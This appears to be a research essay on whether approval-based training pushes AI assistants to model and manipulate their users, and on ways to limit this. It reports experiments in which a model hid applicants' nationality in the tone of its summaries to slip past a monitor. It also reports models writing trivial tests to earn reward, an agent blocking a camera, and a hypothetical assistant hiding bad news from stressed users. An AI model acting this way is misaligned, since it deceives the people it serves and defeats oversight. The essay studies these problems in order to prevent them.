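Other work has been more positive. Sarangi and Salam cite Lu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that this kind of training can raise scores on theory-of-mind tests, and their own study found the same on familiar tests. Sarangi and Salam also used only one small model and fairly few training examples. Larger models or more varied stories might produce skills in reasoning about beliefs that carry over to new problems, as reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic puzzles has done for those subjects.

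The experiment is good evidence against one version of drift, in which rewarding success gradually builds an all-purpose model of minds. It is much weaker evidence against drift in general, because a shortcut can also depend on the person, as it did for the chatbot that learned to encourage harmful wishes in users who liked red. Shortcuts fail when circumstances change, but circumstances change very little when a company trains an assistant on its own users' clicks and then serves the same users. The assistant's learned habits would mostly keep working there.

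### What knowing the person adds to persuasion

A detailed picture of someone should be most valuable in persuasion, where success means changing that person's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this benefit in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, a conversation moved them 9.4 points further towards it than a control group moved.

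The researchers told the models about the participant in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it into the prompt. The second was to train models on past conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third, a reward model given all this information picked the most promising of several candidate replies. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point.

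Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. For open models, choosing replies with a reward model that predicted changes of opinion added 2.32 points. Models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.30 points per claim, so the information about the participant had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims.

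The gain may be so small because a fact about someone helps only if it changes which action is best. In these conversations, people who disagreed with a position at the start moved further than average, by 15.2 points. But if giving many facts is the best approach for everyone, knowing who disagrees doesn't help the model choose. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the two groups of users preferred opposite advice, so the model gained a lot by telling them apart.

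A system that gains little persuasive power from personal information can still mislead people with methods that would work on a stranger. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. When prompted to concentrate on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts.

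The figure of 0.43 points also measures only what a profile adds to a conversation, not the full value of modelling a person. Even the "unpersonalised" models in conversations could read what the participant wrote and answer that participant's own objections. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a fixed 200-word message from the same model. That advantage may come partly from fitting replies to the person and partly from saying more.

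### Why an earlier experiment seemed to find more

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger number. In the study, 900 people held short debates on American political and social questions against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

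That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant ($P$ = 0.04), but in their *Author Correction* (September 2026) they report that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in the odds (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, $P$ = 0.07). They now write that the comparison alone cannot establish that personal information gave GPT-4 any extra advantage.

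The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues compared two groups of only 150 debates each, so their interval includes both a small benefit and a very large one. The difference in design might still matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts. If a debater can make only a few points, choosing the ones that suit the listener could help more. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied averaged nine minutes, and some models made more than 25 factual claims in one conversation. An experiment that varied both the length limit and the personal information could test this explanation.

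*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes later findings on personalised persuasion as conflicting, and suggests that this may be because some experiments personalise by demographics and others by opinions. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Demographics may be poor clues to what persuades someone. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, say their earlier null result for demographic targeting might be a lower bound on the effect, because they had tested one model with one style of prompt. Pooling the literature doesn't help yet, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that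 explicitly used personalisation.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that whether personalisation can help is the wrong question, because a persuader who may tailor a message has strictly more options than one who may not. The value of information is never negative for the same reason. The size of the gain is what matters for drift, and for political opinions the best estimate so far is less than half a point in a hundred.

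This estimate may not apply directly to training on approval. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much people trusted the system and how much empathy they saw in it, but did not consistently affect whether they donated. An approval reward comes from a judgement much closer to trust than to a donation. If suiting the analyst's mood makes her like the assistant more without changing her opinions, an experiment on persuasion will record almost no effect, but her click will still reward the assistant for doing it.

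### How people economise

People have had ample opportunity to become good at modelling one another, but they still skip it when they can. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) examines communication when a speaker and a listener cannot see all the same objects. A listener asked for "the ruler" could work out which rulers the speaker can see. The speaker could make this unnecessary by asking for "the short metal ruler" instead. In the subtitle's words, speakers "help listeners account for asymmetries in visual perspective". A listener who expects this help can save effort and accept an occasional mistake.

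Suppose a listener picks the right object 95% of the time without considering what the speaker can see, and 99% of the time by considering it (the numbers are invented). The extra effort prevents four mistakes in a hundred, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding those mistakes matters more than the effort. If the speaker adds a word or two that raises the first figure to 98%, the same effort prevents only one mistake in a hundred. The analyst can help her assistant in the same way by asking for "every order from March".

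More information about a person does not automatically help a human persuader either. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who received their opponent's personal details were no more persuasive than people who did not. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but too uncertain to show that the details did harm. The debaters had only a few minutes to write each argument, which left little time to use a profile.

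People show that a capable agent can manage well with a thin model of others, meaning one that contains little beyond their goals. That gives much less reason to expect a language model to keep to a thin one. A person has limited attention and must make the effort of richer modelling afresh in each conversation, whereas training can turn the same inference into a habit that takes a language model almost no extra effort.

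### When a thin model would last

A thin instructor model should be stable if knowing more about the person would not change the best action, or if the assistant reads people too inaccurately for its guesses to improve its results. The first condition holds when the analyst has stated her goal in full and a program checks the whole file. It can also hold under an approval reward, if one style of reply suits nearly everybody. The second holds when messages are short, the assistant has no memory of earlier conversations and the relevant mood is rare. In the mood case, if accuracy were below 60%, training would counteract drift by weakening any link between mood and report that had formed by chance.

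Memory can remove that protection even if the reward stays the same. From one hurried line, the assistant may judge the analyst's mood correctly 55% of the time and lose by acting on it. After months of conversations, it may be right 80% of the time and gain 0.04. Longer projects have a similar effect because they give the assistant more to observe and more occasions when her reaction matters.

Personalised rewards would add to the pressure to model the person. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, point out that standard training on human feedback uses one reward model for everyone, as if all users had the same preferences. Suppose half of analysts approve of short replies 90% of the time and long ones 50% of the time, while the other half have the opposite tastes. If nothing in their messages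 shows which half they belong to, a single reward model gives both kinds of reply 0.7, and the assistant gains nothing by learning who prefers what. A reward model that is given each analyst's tastes would score the reply that suits her at 0.9, so an assistant with access to the same information could gain 0.2 by using it.

Nam and colleagues want to correct a real fault, which is that the single reward model leaves half of these analysts with replies they don't like. Most people would be glad for an assistant to learn how long they like its answers to be. But if the information about each analyst includes how she takes bad news, and the assistant is still scored on her approval, the same method would reward it for concealing last month's missing orders from the analysts who would mind most.

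As the underlying models improve, training could also push an assistant from a thin model of its instructor to a richer one. Suppose a developer tests an assistant, finds that its reports don't depend on the analyst's mood, and keeps the same approval reward for its successor. If the old assistant read her mood correctly 55% of the time and the new one does so 80% of the time, training that discouraged the old one from fitting its reports to her mood would encourage the new one to do so.

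## Ways to keep the instructor model limited

A developer can keep an assistant's model of its instructor limited by restricting what the assistant finds out about people, restricting how it may represent them, or changing the scoring so that knowing more about them doesn't raise its score. The developer can't count on the assistant being bad at reading people, because its successor may be good at it.

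### Withholding information about people

If an assistant has no evidence of how the analyst feels, it can't use her mood to score higher. In the export example, the developer could pass her request through a program that corrects the spelling, cuts the remark about her meeting and deletes her earlier messages.

Paul Christiano considered a more ambitious version of this idea in 2021. Developers might train an assistant to say whether exported files are complete, and reward it when its answer matches a person's. The assistant could learn to report what it knows about each file or to predict what a person would say. These give different answers whenever the person is wrong. Christiano feared that prediction might be easier to learn. If developers hid enough facts about people and the training process, prediction would become harder, and the assistant might learn to answer honestly instead.

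Christiano concluded that this probably isn't a good approach. One objection is that the things people make contain information about them. A database, for example, shows which categories its designers found natural. A system could reuse that knowledge to predict people's answers, while an honest policy might gain nothing from it. Christiano thought moderate leaks of this information might be harmless, but they would make him uncomfortable.

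Removing the obvious clues about the instructor may not be enough, because weak clues can be combined. In the mood case, the assistant gains nothing unless it is right about the analyst's mood more than 60% of the time, so a single clue that is right 55% of the time is useless. But a majority vote among seven independent clues of that quality is right about 61% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right about 69% of the time.

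Christiano also objects that the training answers reveal how people think. If people call a file complete whenever its first screen has no gaps, the assistant can work out from their answers that they check only the first screen. Developers can't withhold those answers, because the assistant trains on them.

More generally, he distrusted any method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training well. But he acknowledged that hiding information would defeat some of his arguments that the problem is hard, and said he might return to it if other approaches failed.

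A comment under his post discusses hiding information inside the network. Developers use a second network to extract a fact from the first one's internal activity, and train the first network so that the extraction fails. This works only if the second network hasn't already learned the fact. Facts about people in general are the same in every training run, so the second network could learn them. If it had too little time or computing power to do so, the first network might still hold those facts in a disguised form. The method seems better suited to an individual analyst's mood, which changes from one conversation to the next, though the first network might disguise that too.

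A related proposal tests which policy the system has learned, without limiting what it knows about people. In the export example, developers would have a quick reviewer, who reads the first screen, and a thorough one, who compares every row with the database. They would train the assistant only on files that the quick reviewer had judged correctly, then test it on files where the two reviewers disagree. An assistant that had learned to predict the quick reviewer would fail, and the developers would start again. However, each restart selects for systems that pass the test, so the test becomes less informative the more often developers repeat it. This is the outer-loop problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

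### Banning some models of people

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would have access to facts about people but could model minds only with an approved class of models. If this worked, training couldn't find policies that depend on a richer model. Arbital also proposes to stop the genie from modelling distant alien civilizations, and suggests that this would be easier. Nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the genie's model of the world, whereas leaving people out would disturb nearly all of it. For example, an assistant with no idea of what people do couldn't explain why orders fall at weekends.

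Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why banning particular kinds of modelling as developers notice them tends to fail. If programmers penalise the action a system ranks highest, the system may next choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty. In the page's example, an AI that aims to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise this, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for it. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find a new option.

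*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, which gives the system a reason to choose something close to it.

In the mood case, direct knowledge of the analyst's mood adds 0.08 to average approval. If the developer blocks any direct representation of her mood, the assistant can still gain 0.052 by using her typing errors. Suppose the developer blocks those too, and the assistant notices that 60% of stressed analysts and 10% of calm ones write shortly before a meeting. If it reassures everyone who writes then, it will reassure 12 of the 20 stressed analysts and 8 of the 80 calm ones in every 100, for a gain of 0.036. It would still be withholding bad news from most of the stressed analysts, without using any banned clue.

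The gain shrinks with each ban, so bans can eventually work. If using a clue reduces the assistant's gain by the equivalent of 0.04, it no longer benefits from noticing that someone is writing shortly before a meeting. Arbital's argument also covers only systems that search for whatever best meets some criterion, in a domain too complicated for anyone to list every alternative, and whose programmers can't state exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses has no loophole, because anybody can check the other eight, but human conversation offers far more alternatives. Training on approval is also a search of this kind, even if the assistant never plans anything. Penalising a detectable sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign without stopping the behaviour.

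Arbital therefore recommends approving acceptable strategies rather than banning bad ones. A commenter on the page thought the problem was an argument against maximising a stated goal with a list of exceptions at all, and he expected sensible people to avoid that approach anyway. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, such as systems that do what people would approve of, would contain a similar search.

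### Putting the user model in a separate component

Developers could also put everything the system knows about the user into one component and control its output. ToM-SWE already uses one agent to write code and another to model the user. The modelling agent could fill in a short form with the goal, the deadline and the file format. The analyst could read the form, correct it or switch the modelling agent off.

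Such a form lists the approved facts, so there is no need to ban all the others one by one. But the coding agent must not see the analyst's original messages, or it could infer her mood directly from them. The form can also convey more than its fields state. If it has a box for "short reply preferred" and the two agents train together on her approval, they could learn to use that box to mean "stressed". That one yes-or-no answer would be enough to tell the coding agent which report to give her.

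An experiment shows that training can produce hidden signals like this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash review invented loan applications in two steps. Gemini first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a second model penalised any mention of it. Gemini then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

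With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The summaries hardly ever triggered a penalty, yet the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the model praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Across the whole set, the model's score fell sharply when they changed the stated nationality but kept the correct answers the same, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

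The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result matters for a separate user model because it shows that someone can read everything that passes between two steps, find nothing wrong and still miss a signal. A form with a few fixed fields would leave less room for signals than free text, but the developer would also have to avoid using the final result to reward the component that fills in the form.

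### Removing the reward for influencing people

A ban becomes less reliable as a system gets better at finding ways around it, but the system has no reason to look for them if influencing a person doesn't increase its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) presents methods that remove any incentive to tamper with the reward process, including the feedback that people provide. These methods are meant to keep working however capable the system becomes.

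Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply similar reasoning to what they call *delicate* parts of the world. These are things, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Their method scores each action as though it had left the delicate part alone. Let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ a default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ the state the delicate part would have been in after the default. Up to a constant, the training objective is then

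$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

Suppose the delicate part is the analyst's trust in the assistant. The numbers here are invented. This week, a program checks the file. A plain reply scores 0.80, and one that puts effort into charming her scores 0.75. Next week's score is her approval, which averages 0.70 with ordinary trust and 0.90 if she has been charmed. Under ordinary training, the charming reply has the higher two-week total, 1.65 against 1.50. The path-specific objective, with the plain reply as the default, leaves out the effect of the extra trust. The charming reply then totals only $0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45$, less than the plain reply's 1.50.

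This removes the reward for changing the analyst's trust, but not necessarily the reward for reading her mood. Her stress exists before the assistant replies, and she would still approve more of the reassuring report. The developer could treat her reaction to the report as delicate too. But if her approval were the whole score, every reply would earn the same score and the assistant would have nothing to learn from. The method needs some other measure of good work, such as a row count.

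It also assumes that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. If the analyst's trust isn't stable, an assistant with no reason to win it might still wear it down by accident.

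The objective is also difficult to calculate. Nobody can observe both how much the analyst trusts the assistant after a charming reply and how much she would have trusted it after a plain one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone can't determine the difference when effects last longer than one step. Somebody therefore has to provide a causal model of how her trust responds to messages. This model could be part of the training process instead of the assistant, but it would still be a fairly detailed model of a person.

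### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) describes decoupled approval, which doesn't need such a model. Normally, an assistant sends the analyst a reply and she rates it. With decoupled approval, the assistant sends one reply but asks her to rate another, drawn separately from the same policy.

Suppose a compliment puts her in a good mood and adds 0.2 to whatever she rates next. Under ordinary approval, only replies with compliments get the extra 0.2, so training makes compliments more common. Under decoupled approval, the extra 0.2 goes to whichever reply she happens to be rating, whether or not it contains a compliment. In a simplified version, let $a$ be the reply the assistant sends, $a'$ the one she rates, $f(a')$ her undistorted rating and $\delta(a)$ the distortion that $a$ causes. The average update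 is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(a') + \delta(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(a')\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(a')\,\nabla \log \pi(a')\right].$$

The distortion disappears because the assistant draws $a$ and $a'$ independently and $\nabla \log \pi(a')$ averages to zero.

That calculation assumes the distortion depends only on the reply the assistant sent. But the analyst also has to read the reply she is rating, and a reassuring draft may reassure her as much as a reply that was sent. Decoupled approval therefore protects much better against replies that change how she rates everything than against replies that appeal to her. The experiments in the paper can't show how large this problem is, because the approval came from a trained network instead of a person.

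### MONA

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets plans that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. At step $t$, it maximises

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count and $T$ is the last step. MONA drops the sum and adds an overseer's approval:

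$$r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The system can still act with the future in mind, but it learns to do so from the overseer's judgement rather than from later outcomes.

Suppose the assistant could ask the analyst on Monday how closely she checks her files, then use her answer on Friday to hide a gap. Ordinary training gives the question credit for Friday's high score. MONA gives it credit only if the overseer judges it useful on Monday, which should weaken the incentive to collect information about her for later use. However, if the analyst volunteers that she checks only the first screen, MONA doesn't stop the assistant from using this on Friday, since Friday's reply gets its own score.

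Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

In a programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then weak code that passed them. The model trained with MONA also tried this strategy during training, but it ended up writing better code, as measured by tests the researchers had held back, while earning less reward.

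The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it saw a block go in. When training counted rewards far enough into the future, the agent learned to park one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in only one. The researchers also made the overseer's foresight less accurate, and the agent could still learn the intended behaviour if they let it look a few steps further ahead.

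These are small tests, designed to make cheating possible. The two with language models lasted only two steps, and none involved a person whose moods or habits the system could learn. They give good evidence that MONA can remove the incentive for a plan that spans several steps, but no direct evidence about modelling an instructor. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model that acquired a habit of reading people through training on human text could keep it.

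### A model of the approver

Decoupled approval and MONA both depend on somebody's judgement, so the system may model the approver instead of the instructor. Garrabrant and Shah similarly thought that feedback on steps would teach a system about the people giving the feedback. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA, the system still has an incentive to make a human rater *think* that an action will turn out well.

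MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward by itself. The MONA paper gives sycophancy as an example. Sending a reassuring report to a stressed analyst is also a single step, so if she is the approver, the full gain of 0.08 remains.

Checking the overseer's judgement against results can bring back the original problem. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which no longer changed during training, and scoring its decision. The model that wrote the summaries quickly learned to signal nationality through their tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. Because the overseer's opinion then matters more,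 predicting it accurately becomes more useful to the model.

A developer could choose an approver the assistant knows nothing about and show that person only the stated goal, the log and the draft report, without the analyst's messages. The analyst's stress then couldn't affect the score, so the assistant would gain nothing by detecting it. The assistant could still learn what approvers like on average, and if they prefer reassuring reports, it would write reassuring reports for everyone. The use limit would hold for the analyst, but her report would still leave out last month's missing orders.

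Farquhar and colleagues list approvers that would be harder to win over with a pleasant manner, including rules written in advance, prediction markets and whole research projects on whether an action was wise. They also warn that letting the system explain why its action is good could make single-step reward hacking more likely. An assistant that argues for its own report has another chance to persuade the approver, so a developer might prefer that the approver judge only the file and the report.

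MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players initially mistook for a blunder. A human overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to matter more once systems could make plans that people can't evaluate.

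### Whether the limit is worth its price

The strictest limits would reduce a system's usefulness far more. Christiano didn't expect people to give up that much usefulness for a behaviorist genie, and in his comment on Arbital he also doubted that doing so would add much safety. He found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could nearly control but that became dangerous once it started to model people. He thought such a danger would suggest a deep fault, which would probably cause trouble some other way.

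Rohin Shah made a related argument in a 2019 comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. If 20 bits are needed to pick the right behaviour from about a million, a system that gets only 12 is left with 256 candidates. The most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Shah argued that such systems understand people very well, so any system that avoids modelling people must be less useful.

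He agreed that few researchers were working on AI without human models, but thought this was because the work would matter only in unusual circumstances. Either the world would have to coordinate very well, or one group would have to get so far ahead that it could accept worse performance. That group would also need a plan that worked even though its AI couldn't consider how society would react.

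*Thoughts on Human Models* argued for more work on safe AI that avoids modelling people, because such work was neglected. Kumar and Garrabrant found that nearly all practical proposals for safe AI included some model of people, while the work that avoided such models was mostly theoretical. Garrabrant later said that they had undersold this point. He also admitted a larger weakness, that he had no good answer when people asked him what to do instead.

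By then his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought developers would struggle to separate safe from dangerous reasoning about people, because both use the same knowledge. It might be much easier to separate reasoning about transistors from reasoning about people, and to stop a system as soon as it started on the latter. He was dissatisfied with every option and wanted people to explore several, and he didn't claim that avoiding human models was likely to succeed.

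Shah supported using AI more for science and manufacturing than for marketing, but he worried about what would happen as a system without human models became far more intelligent than people. If it had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who controlled them. It could then learn very quickly, and its developers would have done nothing to make it safe around people. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever.

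They disagreed about systems that model people as little as possible, which is close to a representation limit. A use limit has a different drawback, as the two invented cases show.

| | Analysts who get the right file (format case) | Analysts who approve of the report (mood case) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 78% | 92% |
| Use limit | 78% | 84% |
| Representation limit | 70% | 84% |

The eight-point loss in the format case is the kind Shah described, and only the representation limit causes it. In the mood case, both limits lower approval, but every analyst now learns about last month's missing orders.

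A use limit is therefore much less of a loss for the people the assistant serves, but it puts the boundary where Garrabrant thought it would be hardest to draw. The assistant would know that the analyst is under stress, and developers would have to ensure it used this only to work out what she needs. They could test this by varying her mood while keeping her goal fixed, but would have to repeat the tests after each round of training. A company that judges its assistant by users' clicks would also see the assistant's approval fall from 92% to 84%, while a competitor's assistant without the limit stayed at 92%.
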